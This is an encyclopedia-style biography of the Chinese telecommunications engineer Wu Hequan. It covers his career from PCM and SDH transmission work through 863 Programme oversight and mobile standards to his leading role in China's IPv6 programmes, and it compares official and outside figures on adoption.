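# Wu Hequan: telecommunications engineer and adviser on China's internet and artificial intelligence

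## Education, career and the Chinese Academy of Engineering

Wu Hequan (邬贺铨, born 16 January 1943) is a Chinese telecommunications engineer who became known for his work on digital and optical fibre transmission and later advised on national network policy. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE) elected him in 1999, and he was one of its vice presidents from 2002 to 2010. He also directed the expert committee of China's state programme for a next-generation internet, and in 2013 he became head of the Internet Society of China. Officials, conference organisers and journalists consult him because he developed equipment for the state network and later sat on the committees that advised the government on which technologies to back.

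China Daily's *Wu Hequan, promoter of Ipv6 in China* (2024) credits him with pioneering work on telecommunications systems and a large part in the spread of IPv6, the version of the Internet Protocol designed to replace IPv4 and provide far more addresses. A longer China Daily profile, *Individual Recipient of the 2024 World Internet Conference Distinguished Contribution Award* (2025), adds that he led major projects for 3G, 4G and 5G mobile networks and for many years attended study-group meetings of ITU-T, the standards arm of the United Nations telecommunications agency. Both articles marked an award that the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, gave to seven individuals in 2024. They are closer to prize citations than to independent assessments, and "led" can mean supervising a national programme as well as doing technical design.

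He is a different person from Wu Jiangxing (邬江兴), a CAE academician with the same surname. Wu Jiangxing heads a national research centre for digital switching systems and, according to China Daily's *Wu Jiangxing* (2023), helped run the communications expert group of the 863 Programme, the state's high-technology research programme.

### From Wuhan to Chongqing, 1960 to 1993

Wu was born in Guangzhou to a family whose ancestral home was in nearby Panyu. In 1960 he entered the Wuhan Institute of Posts and Telecommunications (武汉邮电学院), a specialist college for the industry in which he spent his career. After he graduated in 1964, the state, which then assigned graduates to jobs, sent him to the research institute of the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications.

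Besides regulating, that ministry ran the country's post and telephone services and had its own colleges, research institutes and equipment factories. It could take a new transmission system from a sketch to a working telephone line by itself, and an engineer could move between laboratory and factory while keeping, in effect, the same employer. Wu's first three decades of work followed this pattern.

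From 1969 to 1975 he worked at the 505 Factory in Meishan, a town in Sichuan. The date and place fit the "Third Front", a campaign that began in 1964 to build up industry deep inland, away from the coast and the Soviet border in case of war. The Cultural Revolution was also disrupting research institutes in these years, and many engineers left laboratories for factories and farms. It is unclear whether either was the reason for Wu's transfer.

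In 1975, aged 32, he moved to Chongqing, also in the south-west, and stayed in the posts and telecommunications system there until 1993, when he was 50. Because this period came before his senior posts in Beijing, it is the most likely time for his hands-on work in transmission.

### CATT, Datang and a conflict over dates

According to the more detailed of two chronologies, in June 1993 Wu became vice president and chief engineer of the China Academy of Telecommunications Technology (CATT, 电信科学技术研究院), a state research institute in Beijing. After 24 years in the south-west, he had returned to the successor of the ministry institute he joined as a graduate. The chief engineer is the institute's senior technical officer, who approves designs, sets technical priorities and answers for the work of many teams. The systems CATT produced in those years were therefore not necessarily his inventions.

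In the same chronology, the post ends in January 2002. The World Economic Forum's *Wu Hequan*, a short entry in its directory of people, lists him at CATT from 1997 to 2003. The earlier dates are more credible. The Forum's entry skips from 1964 to 1997, leaving out Meishan and Chongqing, so it is plainly condensed. It also dates his "current position" at the CAE from 2002, which would mean he held both jobs for a year. Its heading calls him president of the Internet Society of China, a post he took up in 2013, but the text evidently dates from his time as CAE vice president, so someone updated the heading but not the text. The year 1997 may mark a promotion or a reorganisation inside CATT, but that is a guess.

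He was also a vice president of Datang, the telecommunications group that grew out of CATT. He cannot have held this post in 1993, because Datang took shape only at the end of the 1990s. In 1998 the government folded the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications into a new Ministry of Information Industry, and around the same time it began turning state research institutes into businesses that had to support themselves through sales. CATT had once done design work for the ministry's factories. It now put its commercial work into Datang, which competed with foreign suppliers and newer Chinese firms such as Huawei and ZTE to sell equipment to telephone operators.

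Datang is best known for TD-SCDMA, a Chinese standard for third-generation mobile networks, which CATT submitted to the International Telecommunication Union in 1998. Wu was chief engineer at the time, which is partly why he is said to have led 3G projects. However, Li Shihe led the technical work at CATT and is the engineer most closely associated with the standard's design, so Wu's role is better described as senior oversight.

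### Did he work at the Wuhan research institute?

Nothing in the chronology of Wu's employers supports the accounts that place him on the staff of the Wuhan Research Institute of Posts and Telecommunications (武汉邮电科学研究院), which is famous in China for its early work on optical fibre. China Daily's *Zhao Zisen* (2024) describes Zhao, a founder of the country's fibre industry, working in a modestly equipped clean room at the institute in 1979. By that year, Wu had been in Chongqing for four years.

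Wu can easily be mistaken for a former employee of the research institute, partly because its Chinese name differs by only a few characters from that of the college where he studied. The institute grew out of the college in the 1970s, a decade after he had left.

The other is the 2018 merger in which the government combined the Wuhan institute, which had also become a business group, with Datang to form China Information Communication Technology Group (中国信科). Ziqin Sang, an engineer who joined the Wuhan institute in 1998, worked for its member company Fiberhome and returned in 2006 to help set up a state key laboratory for optical communication, according to ITU's *Ziqin Sang*. By 2022 Yu Shaohua, the director of the state key laboratory for optical fibre communication, was also the merged group's chief engineer, according to China Daily's *Yu Shaohua* (2022).

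The author note in Wu and Han's *从防治新冠病毒流行病实践中获取教益* (2020), a page of messages from scientists in a Chinese journal, lists Wu as an adviser to the merged company. He came to the group through CATT and Datang rather than through its Wuhan laboratories. The available evidence suggests that he studied in Wuhan but never held a staff post at the research institute there.

### Election to the academy

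The CAE dates from 1994 and is an institution of the State Council, China's cabinet, according to MDWiki's *Chinese Academy of Engineering*. It is mainly a body of elected members, called academicians, who carry out studies for ministries and advise the government on engineering. Unlike the older Chinese Academy of Sciences, it does not run a large network of research institutes.

Academicians are elected for life, and the title is the highest that a Chinese engineer can hold. The academy admits new members every two years. Existing academicians and learned societies nominate candidates, members in each candidate's field assess the record, and election is by secret ballot. Few people are admitted for a country with millions of engineers. In 2023 the CAE and the Chinese Academy of Sciences together admitted 133. The CAE groups its members into divisions by field. *Academician of Chinese Academy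 of Engineering*, an encyclopedia article, lists 134 members in medicine and health but only 71 in engineering management. Wu belongs to the division for information and electronic engineering.

Unlike a press profile, Wu's election to the academy in 1999 shows that other senior engineers in his field, who were able to judge his work, thought it good enough. But he was 56 and already chief engineer of a leading state institute, and Chinese engineering honours commonly reward directing large projects as well as personal invention, so his election doesn't clearly show how much he had designed himself.

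Academy membership is for life, but in March 2026 the names of three defence scientists disappeared from the official roster, according to Caixin Global's *Three Top Defense Scientists Removed From China's Elite Engineering Academy* (2026). One was the radar specialist Wu Manqing, a former vice president of the CAE whose surname is written with a different character from Wu Hequan's. NTD's *3 Military Tech Experts Removed From China's Top Engineering Academy* reported that 989 members remained on the list. The academy also had 145 foreign members by July 2026, according to Zhao (2026), in *中国工程院外籍院士颁牌仪式在北京举行*.

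### Vice president, 2002 to 2010

Wu left CATT in January 2002 to become a vice president of the academy, and served until January 2010. The academy's president and several vice presidents divide responsibility for its elections, divisions, advisory studies and foreign relations. The vice presidency is a government post as well as a scientific one, with a rank close to that of a vice minister. The State Council can remove a vice president, and it removed Wu Manqing in mid-2025, according to a report by NTD, a broadcaster hostile to the Chinese government, that cited the state news agency Xinhua.

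It is unclear which part of the academy's internal business Wu Hequan handled. His outside duties in those years are easier to establish and explain much of his later standing. The World Economic Forum lists him as a vice-director of the advisory committee for state informatisation, the Chinese term for bringing computers and networks into government and the economy. He also sat on the advisory committee of the National Basic Research Programme, which funded basic science, and directed the experts' committee for the next-generation internet project. He held posts in the China Institute of Communications and the Chinese Institute of Electronics, the country's two main professional societies for his field.

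Such committees only advise, and the ministries that convene them are free to ignore their advice. They exert influence by helping to choose which problems a five-year programme will fund and by reviewing what the money has produced. Wu (2004), writing from the academy, did this kind of review in *对我国通信高技术研究的世纪开局的述评*, which covers the state's high-technology research in communications under the five-year plan for 2001 to 2005. He began with the changing services that people wanted from networks, derived from them what research had to deliver, and then reviewed strategy and interim results in three areas: new information networks, high-capacity optical transport, and mobile systems beyond the third generation. He was assessing other laboratories' work, having left his own about a decade earlier.

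### Political seats and the 2002 prize

Wu, a member of the Chinese Communist Party, has also held seats in both of China's national political assemblies. He was a delegate to the 8th National People's Congress (1993–1998), the national legislature. He was still working in Chongqing when it opened in March 1993, three months before his appointment at CATT. The congress has nearly 3,000 delegates, meets in full for about two weeks a year and almost never votes down a proposal from the leadership.

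He later served on the 10th and 11th National Committees of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, from 2003 to 2013. The Conference is an advisory body that meets alongside the National People's Congress each March and cannot pass laws. Its members come from the Communist Party, the smaller permitted parties and many professions, including science, and can submit written proposals to which government departments are expected to reply. Specialists use their seats mostly to raise technical matters with ministries and to take questions from the press each year. Membership is as much an honour as a job and does not imply political power.

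In 2002, his first year as vice president, Wu received the Science and Technology Progress Award of the Ho Leung Ho Lee Foundation, which four Hong Kong businessmen endowed in 1994 to reward scientists in China. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *A Galaxy of 30 CAS Members Honored* (2002) describes the ceremony in Beijing on 16 October, which honored 57 winners in fields from mathematics to earth sciences. Thirty were members of the Academy of Sciences, and Wu, a member of the engineering academy, was among the other 27. The award confirmed his high standing in the profession but, with so many recipients that year, did not single out any one achievement.

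## Digital and optical fibre transmission

Wu's field was transmission, the part of telecommunications that carries calls and data between exchanges. Its basic problem is that a cable between two cities is expensive to lay, but one telephone call uses only a tiny part of its capacity. Engineers therefore try to fit as many calls as possible on each cable while keeping them separable at the far end.

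### Thirty calls on one line

Early networks sent a voice between exchanges as a continuously varying electrical signal. Each amplifier along the route strengthened the noise together with the voice, so long-distance calls could be hard to hear. Researchers took up pulse-code modulation (PCM) in the late 1950s because of this sensitivity to noise, according to Fujitsu's company history page *PCM-24 Digital Transmission Equipment (1966)*. PCM turns the voice into 0s and 1s. Equipment along the line only has to detect each incoming pulse and send out a clean copy, so noise does not build up with distance.

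A telephone channel contains frequencies up to about 3,400 hertz. To reconstruct a signal, the equipment must measure it more than twice per cycle of its highest frequency, or over 6,800 times a second in this case. The standard rate of 8,000 leaves a margin for imperfect filters. The equipment rounds each measurement to one of 256 levels, which takes 8 bits to record. One voice therefore needs 8,000 × 8 = 64,000 bits a second, or 64 kbit/s.

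Successive samples of one voice are 125 microseconds apart, and the line can carry other calls in between. The European version of PCM, which China adopted, divides the 125 microseconds into 32 slots of 8 bits, so the line runs at 32 × 64 kbit/s = 2.048 Mbit/s. Only 30 of the 32 slots carry calls, which is why the Chinese name is "30/32-channel" PCM. Of the other two, one holds a pattern that marks the start of each set of 32, and the other carries signalling, such as the digits a caller dials. The United States and Japan used 24 channels at 1.544 Mbit/s.

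To carry more calls, engineers combined four 2.048 Mbit/s signals of 30 calls each into one, then combined four of the resulting signals, and so on. Each signal came from equipment with its own clock, and no two clocks ran at exactly the same speed. The multiplexer, the machine that combines the signals, inserted extra bits to make up the difference, so the 120-call signal ran at 8.448 Mbit/s rather than 8.192, four times 2.048. After three rounds of combining, a line carried 1,920 calls at about 140 Mbit/s, but because of the extra bits, operators could not know in advance where any one call lay in the signal. To take off 30 calls at a town along the route, an operator had to undo all three rounds, remove the 30-call signal and combine the rest again.

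### The synchronous digital hierarchy

The synchronous digital hierarchy (SDH), an international standard for combining signals on optical fibre, avoids most of this work by making all the equipment follow a common reference clock. It sends data in frames, 8,000 a second, the same rate as PCM sampling. Engineers draw each frame as a grid of 9 rows and 270 columns with one byte (8 bits) in each cell, so the data rate is 9 × 270 × 8 × 8,000 = 155.52 Mbit/s. Interleaving four such signals byte by byte, with no extra bits, gives 622.08 Mbit/s. A laser sends the bits down the fibre as flashes of light.

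Each byte in the grid repeats 8,000 times a second, which gives it exactly the capacity needed for one telephone voice. Not all of the 2,430 bytes can carry calls. The first nine columns hold housekeeping data, and each 2.048 Mbit/s signal takes up four columns, or 36 bytes, of which 32 hold its slots and the rest are used to locate and monitor it. The frame has room for 63 of these signals, each carrying 30 calls, for a total of 1,890, slightly fewer than the older 140 Mbit/s system carried.

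| Signal | Rate | Telephone calls |
|---|---|---|
| One voice channel | 64 kbit/s | 1 |
| Basic PCM group | 2.048 Mbit/s | 30 |
| Four PCM groups | 8.448 Mbit/s | 120 |
| SDH, lowest rate | 155.52 Mbit/s | 1,890 |
| SDH, next rate | 622.08 Mbit/s | 7,560 |

In return, SDH made signals easier for operators to handle. The columns of each signal lie at known intervals across the frame. Clocks still drift a little, so SDH lets a signal start at a slightly different byte from one frame to the next and records the starting place in a field called a pointer. A machine at an intermediate town reads the pointer, copies out the columns it needs, writes new data into the same places and passes everything else on unchanged.

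### The Chongqing years

Chongqing, where Wu worked from 1975 to 1993, seems to have played an important part in the history of Chinese PCM. In *“下山办院”培养实战型专业技术人才*, an interview with Chongqing Daily (2021), the president of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Gao Xinbo, said that the university had developed the first 24-channel and 30/32-channel PCM sets to meet international standards, as well as a 120-channel multiplexer and the test instruments for all this equipment.

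Gao was promoting the university and did not name Wu or give any dates. Wu worked in the same city and industry, so he may have contributed to these machines, but no evidence links him to a particular one. Chinese work on PCM began outside Chongqing. According to Tsinghua University's biographical note *吴佑寿院士简介*, the Tsinghua engineer Wu Youshou (吴佑寿) built an experimental eight-channel PCM terminal in 1958, when Wu Hequan was 15.

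The author note to Wu's 2004 review of state communications research is better evidence that he did engineering work himself. According to the note, he spent many years researching and developing fibre transmission systems before turning to strategy and project management. The author note in Wu (2020), a short article on 5G, still gives digital and optical communication systems as his main field. Neither note lists the equipment he designed.

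### The SDH systems and their award

Wu's listed honours include only one for transmission work, a second-class State Science and Technology Progress Award for SDH optical transmission systems running at 155 and 622 Mbit/s. The chronology that lists the award dates it to 1988, which is almost certainly wrong.

According to Cai, Guo and colleagues (2000), physicists at Xiamen University, the international committee responsible for the SDH standard began work on it only in July 1986. In February 1988 the committee agreed the first three recommendations, which set the bit rates, the interface between network nodes and the frame structure, and it published them in 1989. To win an award in 1988, a Chinese team would have had to design, build and test two complete systems within months of that agreement, before the recommendations were published.

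China's domestic industry was also at an earlier stage in 1988. *作为“技术-价值实践”的自主创新*, a history of China's mobile industry by Long, Yu and Mou (2024), reports that the national first-class prize that year went to the DS-2000, the country's first computer-controlled digital telephone exchange. The year 1998 fits the SDH systems far better, because the standards were mature by then and Wu had been chief engineer of CATT for five years. A mistyped digit would explain the error, but this remains an inference without an official list of winners to confirm it.

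How much the award shows about the work depends on its date. In 1988 a 622 Mbit/s SDH system would have been among the first in the world. Around 2000, Wang Zhigong's *光纤通信系统超高速集成电路设计*, a survey of high-speed optical circuits, reported that operators worldwide were widely installing 2.5 Gbit/s systems and had begun to use 10 Gbit/s. If the prize dates from 1998, it recognised China's ability to make equipment to an international standard, at speeds the leading manufacturers had already passed.

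State prizes for large systems also have many winners. Long, Yu and Mou note that when a 4G project won the top national prize in 2016, the mobile engineer Zhang Ping ranked fifth among the main contributors and his university ninth among the organisations. Wu's award is good evidence that he had a leading part in the SDH systems, but it does not show how much of the work he designed himself and how much he directed.

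### International standards

SDH works only if every manufacturer puts each byte in the same place, so transmission engineers spend much of their time in standards meetings. The main forum is ITU-T, which succeeded the committee that wrote the SDH recommendations. Governments and companies send written proposals to its study groups, where delegates negotiate a common text.

The World Internet Conference's profile of Wu in China Daily says he had "an active role in shaping global network standards" at these meetings. It doesn't name any recommendation he drafted or any post he held, such as study-group chair or editor of a text. His 2004 review gives more specific examples of Chinese influence, but they come from other people's research. One project on network management led to ITU-T recommendation X.781 and to a draft of another, M.3031. A long-distance fibre trial contributed to a draft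 on Raman amplifiers, which strengthen a signal inside the transmission fibre.

### From engineer to research manager

China launched the 863 Programme in March 1986 but did not make communications one of its themes until 1993. Long, Yu and Mou credit the change to a proposal by Ye Peida of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and other scholars. Wu headed the theme's expert group.

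Wu Hequan's author note does not give dates for his term, but it had ended by late 2004, when he was deputy head of the programme's supervisory committee. According to China Daily, Wu Jiangxing was vice chairman of the expert group during the five-year plans that ran from 1996 to 2005, so the two men may well have served together.

Wu's review, published in *Acta Electronica Sinica* in December 2004, is an insider's account. An 863 grant supported the paper, and Wu thanked two members of the expert group, Guo Yunfei and Wang Baiyi, for information on projects. None of the paper's 35 references is to his own work.

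He began with traffic on the trunk lines between Chinese provinces. These networks were designed around telephone calls, but at the end of 2003 data took up 4.3 times as much bandwidth as voice. Data had been growing by 260% a year and voice by about 30%. Wu expected the ratio to reach 100 by the end of 2005, but his own growth rates give only about 33.

Wu argued that flexibility and recovery from faults had become harder problems than capacity. Operators had plenty of spare fibre after the telecoms boom, and dense wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends many colours of light down one fibre, had greatly increased how much each fibre could carry. Internet traffic comes in bursts, but network staff traditionally set up optical connections in advance and changed them by hand.

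The programme therefore backed the automatically switched optical network (ASON), in which the nodes themselves exchange messages about which links are free, choose a route, set up the connection and look for another path if a link fails. By late 2004 researchers had written their own control software and connected five optical nodes in a mesh, which Wu called the first ASON test network in China. A mesh has more than one route between nodes, so the researchers could test whether connections survived a fault. They expected to finish the full equipment at the end of 2004 and begin network trials in 2005, so ASON was still unproven in a commercial network.

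Another team sent 160 channels of 10 Gbit/s each over 5,490 km without converting the light back into an electrical signal. The total, 1.6 Tbit/s, is about 2,600 times the rate of the 622 Mbit/s SDH system. Fewer than one bit in a trillion arrived wrong, which means less than one error every 100 seconds on a 10 Gbit/s channel. However, the team used a laboratory loop, in which light passes repeatedly through the same shorter stretch of fibre, so the result does not show how the system would perform on a real route, with uneven fibre, changing temperatures and repairs.

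Wu reported the programme's results but did not personally produce them. He contributed by helping to decide, as head of the expert group and later as a supervisor, what kinds of research the state should fund.

### 3G, 4G and 5G

The World Internet Conference credits Wu with leading major projects for three generations of mobile networks. The jobs he held support this claim best for 3G, because he was CATT's chief engineer while it developed the 3G standard TD-SCDMA. According to Long, Yu and Mou, CATT began work on the underlying radio technique in 1995, merged it with a design from the German company Siemens and submitted the result on 30 June 1998, the last day for proposals. The International Telecommunication Union accepted it in May 2000.

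In *第三代移动通信* (2000), written for other engineers, Wu surveyed the main 3G standards, described the technical features of TD-SCDMA and predicted that mobile users would outnumber fixed-line users within ten years. China did not license commercial 3G services until January 2009, seven years after he left CATT.

His connection with 4G began with FuTURE, an 863 project on what engineers then called "Beyond 3G". In the 2004 review, Wu wrote that the project aimed to build a trial system by the end of 2005, with peak speeds of 30 to 50 Mbit/s over wide areas. The teams had largely finished simulating the radio links and were starting to design hardware. Wu oversaw this research through his roles in the 863 Programme, but engineers at other institutions carried it out. Long, Yu and Mou trace TD-LTE, the 4G standard that China promoted, to a team that Wang Yingmin led at Datang from 2005, three years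 after Wu left.

A separate state project, "New Generation Broadband Mobile Communication Network", ran from 2006 to 2015, according to Xinhua's *National Major Science and Technology Project Makes China a Hopeful 5G Bellwether* (2016). Biographical notes on Wu from the 2010s commonly call him its chief engineer (总师). If they are right, this was his most important post in 4G and early 5G work, and the most likely basis for the conference's statement. *中国5G的进展*, a set of government slides by Chen (2017), shows the same project funding 5G research alongside the 863 Programme.

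The 863 Programme's own 5G project began in June 2013. You, Pan and colleagues (2014) described its plan in *5G 移动通信发展趋势与若干关键技术*, with Wu as the last of five authors. They expected mobile internet traffic to grow a thousandfold in ten years. To meet that demand, they sought to use radio spectrum and other resources ten times more efficiently, get about 25 times the throughput from denser and smarter networks, and use four times as much spectrum (10 × 25 × 4 = 1,000). The project had seven parts, led by universities, research institutes and Huawei. The paper lists Wu only as a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, with no post in the project.

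The paper's lead author, You Xiaohu, directed the state key laboratory of mobile communications at Southeast University in Nanjing. The laboratory's five-year report, *国家重点实验室五年工作总结报告* (2017), lists Wu as chair of its academic committee. Such committees advise on research directions and review results, while the director runs the laboratory.

The 863 project's 2014 plan was for 5G to use spectrum ten times as efficiently as 4G, but in his 2020 article Wu put the improvement at threefold. He also reported a thirtyfold increase in peak speed and support for a million sensors per square kilometre.

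## The next-generation internet and IPv6

Wu directed the expert committee of the next-generation internet programme, which began in 2003 and built networks on IPv6. The Internet Protocol sets the format of the addresses that every packet of data carries. IPv4, the version in general use since the 1980s, has 32-bit addresses, which allows 2³² (about 4.3 billion) of them. IPv6, designed in the 1990s, has 128-bit addresses, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

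China came late to the internet and got few IPv4 addresses for its size. In APNIC's *IPv6 in China* (2019), Geoff Huston, chief scientist of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, counted 301 million IPv4 addresses for 741 million Chinese users. Operators made up the difference with network address translation (NAT). A NAT device gives each computer behind it a private address, replaces that address with a shared public one in outgoing packets, and keeps a table for sending replies back to the right computer. This works well enough for browsing, but an outside machine cannot normally open a connection to a computer behind the device, and many customers may appear to a website to have the same address.

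Moving from IPv4 to IPv6 is difficult because the two versions are not directly compatible. An IPv4 packet has no room for a 128-bit IPv6 address. A network can run both versions side by side ("dual stack"), translate between them, or wrap packets of one kind inside packets of the other. All three cost money, and an early adopter gains little until others follow.

### The CNGI programme

The State Council approved the China Next Generation Internet programme (CNGI) in August 2003, according to Li Weitao's China Daily report *Future of the Internet begins to take shape* (2006). *Design of CERNET2* (Wu Jianping, Li and Li, 2005) lists the eight state bodies that led it: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency; the ministries of science and technology, information industry, and education; the State Council's information office; the natural science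 foundation; and the two academies. The CAE, where Wu Hequan was a vice president, coordinated the programme.

China wanted IPv6 for its addresses, but also because a change of protocol gave Chinese manufacturers a chance to catch up with foreign firms such as Cisco and Juniper, which dominated the market for the large routers at the core of IPv4 networks. In *CNGI-CERNET2*, Wu Jianping, Wang and Yang (2011) wrote that China expected its industry to be better placed than it had been in the first generation of the internet.

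In the first phase, from 2003 to 2005, the programme funded experimental networks and work on technical problems. The second phase, from 2006 to 2010, was for commercial networks and applications. Five telecoms operators built dual-stack backbones, the universities built an IPv6-only backbone, and exchange centres in Beijing and Shanghai connected these networks to each other and to networks abroad. A third and final phase began in 2016, according to APNIC's *China’s first IPv6-only backbone network to connect a further 1,200 campuses* (2017).

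Beijing Review (2007) said that the expert committee oversaw the project and that Wu chaired it. The author note to Wu's *对网络体系变革的思考* (2019), an article on network architecture, describes his role more precisely as responsibility for the programme's technical management. The eight bodies kept formal control, so the committee probably advised on technical plans and examined results.

No known account links Wu to a particular design or funding decision, but his interviews show what he wanted from the programme. He told Beijing Review that China had to use the change of technology to make its telecoms industry more innovative and able to compete abroad. He also said a major focus of the first applications was mobile IPv6, because young people wanted the internet on their phones. In Li Weitao's report, he said CNGI had let domestic manufacturers prove their competence and test how mature their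 equipment was.

### Wu Jianping's university network

The best-known part of CNGI was CERNET2, a backbone for universities that opened in December 2004. Tsinghua University and 24 other universities built it under Wu Jianping, a Tsinghua computer scientist whom no published account describes as a relative of Wu Hequan. Wu Jianping had led the older university network, CERNET, since 1994, and the Internet Hall of Fame's *Jianping Wu* credits him with proposing CNGI as well as leading CERNET2's development.

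His team's main choice was to leave IPv4 out of the backbone. Wu Jianping and colleagues gave three reasons: dual-stack machines, which run both IPv4 and IPv6, still need scarce IPv4 addresses; a fault in one version can disturb the other; and computers with both usually connected over IPv4, so dual stack did little to increase IPv6 use.

An IPv6-only network offered few services in its early years, so the team added two ways to reach the IPv4 internet. One wrapped IPv4 packets inside IPv6 packets at the edge of the backbone and unwrapped them on the far side, which also added traffic to an underused network. The other translated between the two versions. The team designed it so that IPv6 users could always open a connection to an IPv4 machine, but did not guarantee the reverse.

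The team also tackled forged addresses. Ordinary routers deliver a packet without checking who sent it. On CERNET2, the switch nearest to a computer recorded the address assigned to it, linked that address to the computer's hardware number and socket, and dropped any later packet that carried a different source address. Operators could then trace an attack, or any other traffic, to a particular machine.

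### The review of September 2006

An expert panel examined the network, whose full name is CNGI-CERNET2/6IX, at Tsinghua on 23 September 2006. Li Han's Tsinghua news item, *Great Progress in China Next-Generation Internet Research*, omits the year, but Li Weitao's article of Monday 25 September 2006 places the review on the previous Saturday.

The network had 25 core nodes in 20 cities, linked at 2.5 to 10 Gbit/s. The panel judged it world-leading and praised its use of only IPv6, its scheme for connecting to IPv4 and its Chinese-made routers.

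Wu Hequan presided over the meeting on behalf of the NDRC, according to Li Han. Li Weitao calls him the panel's vice-director, so someone else may have been its formal head. This was perhaps Wang Chengwei, whom Li Han names first among the nine academicians present. China Daily (2006) reports that the Ministry of Education organised the panel, but the other two reports name the NDRC as the organiser.

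Whatever his exact title, Wu was helping to judge the showpiece of a programme he managed. His academy coordinated CNGI, and he directed the programme's expert committee by September 2007 at the latest and very probably at the time of the review. He also told Li Weitao that CNGI was "now a world-leading Internet network", although that verdict applied to only one university backbone, not the whole programme.

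The verdict is best supported on the choice of protocol. Few networks of national size ran on IPv6 alone, and the Internet Hall of Fame, part of the US-based Internet Society, still calls CERNET2 one of the largest. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, later published both the wrapping method and the address checks, though as experimental documents. The speeds were ordinary, since operators had been installing 10 Gbit/s links for several years.

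The claim of self-reliance is weaker. China Daily reported that experts at the review said the network had freed China from dependence on foreign internet technology. Li Weitao put the domestic share of the routers at 80%. But the IETF's *CERNET2 Experience*, a presentation about the network, lists core routers and switches from Juniper and Cisco as well as from Huawei and Tsinghua Bitway, and Beijing Review reported that Juniper had supplied routers to CNGI. Winning a large share of one network was a real gain for Chinese firms, but it fell well short of making China independent of foreign technology.

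### The lag and the 2017 plan

The programme did not bring IPv6 to ordinary users. Wu Jianping had expected IPv6 to gain significant ground worldwide around 2010. *A Comprehensive Study of Accelerating IPv6 Deployment* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites a figure of 0.6% for IPv6's share of traffic in China in August 2017, which ranked the country 67th in the world. The study also reports that nine of 1,696 popular Chinese websites tested in 2018 responded over IPv6, compared with 2,161 of the world's 10,000 most popular sites.

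According to APNIC's *Increased capacity and deployment is shifting perspective about IPv6 in China* (2019), many Chinese companies regarded IPv6 as a "political task" and carried it out passively because customers had no immediate need for it. Wu Hequan blames the slow adoption on network address translation (NAT). In his view, operators took up NAT while IPv6 was still immature, and it then became entrenched, along with millions of home routers that handled only IPv4. India's internet grew later, when the region's IPv4 addresses had run out, so it went straight to IPv6.

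In November 2017 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued an action plan for IPv6. Xinhua reported that it called for 200 million active IPv6 users by the end of 2018 and 500 million by 2020, and for all networks, applications and devices to support IPv6 by the end of 2025. Ministries issued orders to carry out the plan. In APNIC's *100% by 2025* (2019), Zhang Yuedong of China's national internet registry described 21 measures from the industry ministry, covering mobile networks, data centres and websites, and an end-of-2018 deadline for provincial government sites.

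Huston could see the effect from outside China through small advertisements that APNIC places in web pages and apps. Each one makes the user's browser try to fetch an object available only over IPv6. About 1% of Chinese users succeeded until mid-2018, and about 7% did at the end of the year. The rapid rollout brought reliability problems. About 3% of IPv6 connections from China to APNIC's server in Singapore failed, compared with a world average of 1%, and the failure rate to a test server inside China was 8%. Cui and colleagues recorded traffic on a China Unicom network in the same year and found that it grew tenfold in months, but only 30% of it was encrypted.

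In this second campaign, Wu directed the expert committee for IPv6 deployment (推进IPv6规模部署和应用专家委员会). The committee was at work by June 2018, when the national internet regulator called an enlarged committee meeting and set up a group to decide how to measure progress. There is no evidence that Wu drafted the 2017 plan. His committee promotes the policy, holds an annual conference on it and publishes the annual report on its progress, so the overlap between managing a programme and assessing it has continued since 2006.

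### Official and outside figures

推进IPv6规模部署和应用专家委员会 published its latest results in *中国IPv6发展报告* (2026). China met the government's targets for 2025, which were lower than the action plan seemed to require.

| Measure | Target for 2025 | Official result, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Active IPv6 users | 850 million | 869 million |
| IPv6 share of mobile traffic | 70% | 70.85% |
| IPv6 share of fixed-network traffic | 27% | 32.38% |

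The users made up 77% of everyone online in China. By June 2026 the mobile share had fallen to about 70% and the fixed share had risen to 33.29%.

IPv6 carried only 33.79% of mobile and fixed traffic combined, although the committee presents the 70% mark as historic. Because the combined share is so close to the fixed-network share, mobile networks can have carried only about 4% of the traffic counted. China also missed the 2017 plan's goal of complete IPv6 support by 2025. Of 100 heavily visited commercial websites, 91 offered their home pages over IPv6, as did 77 of the 97 central state-owned companies with websites. According to Zhang's summary, the plan also aimed for more than a billion users by 2025.

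Outside measurements of IPv6 use are much lower than the official figures. APNIC (2025) estimated it at around 45% of Chinese internet users in August 2025, compared with an official figure of 75% that June. Xie Chongfeng of China Telecom had raised the same discrepancy in a comment on Huston's 2019 article. He wrote that the company's internal systems showed more than 130 million IPv6 users, over 40% of its customers, while APNIC had measured about 5%. Huston replied that a second test server, inside China, had given much the same result as the one in Singapore.

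Neither side has fully explained the gap, but part of it may come from what each one counts. A person with IPv6 on a phone and an old IPv4 router at home could qualify as an active user in the official figures and still fail APNIC's test when browsing at home. APNIC's breakdown fits this explanation. Several of China Telecom's provincial 5G networks scored above 95%, but the company's main backbone scored under 39%.

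Both sets of figures show a steep rise since 2017. It is harder to say how much of the rise the plan caused, because IPv6 use also grew elsewhere. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) put the worldwide figure at 42% in April 2026. Google's own figure, which includes little traffic from China, was 50%. By APNIC's numbers, China went from far behind the rest of the world to near the average under the plan.

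### Repair or redesign

In his 2019 article in ZTE's technical journal, Wu wrote that researchers had followed two routes to changing the internet. One was to fix it by adding or amending protocols, which makes it steadily more complicated and less efficient. The other was to replace its architecture outright.

Wu thought attempts to replace the internet outright had failed. His example was GENI, an American project of 2005 that, by his account, tried to solve every problem at once and had made no substantial progress in more than a decade. This is a little unfair to GENI, which was mainly a facility where researchers could try out designs. More usefully, he pointed out that nobody has a mathematical model of internet traffic that comes close to reality, so simulations mislead. Test networks are limited too, because those that researchers can change freely have few real users. A complete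 replacement therefore cannot be tested under realistic conditions before it is deployed everywhere.

Wu uses history to argue that a new network technology does better to start modestly. In the 1980s telephone engineers devised asynchronous transfer mode (ATM), which could carry voice, video and data together. ATM was close to ideal in theory, but it lost to the Internet Protocol (IP), which at first carried only data. Data was a small part of traffic and the telephone network handled it badly, so IP could grow in that area without much opposition. IP also ran over any kind of line. It began to take over voice only in the 1990s, and eventually took over everything else.

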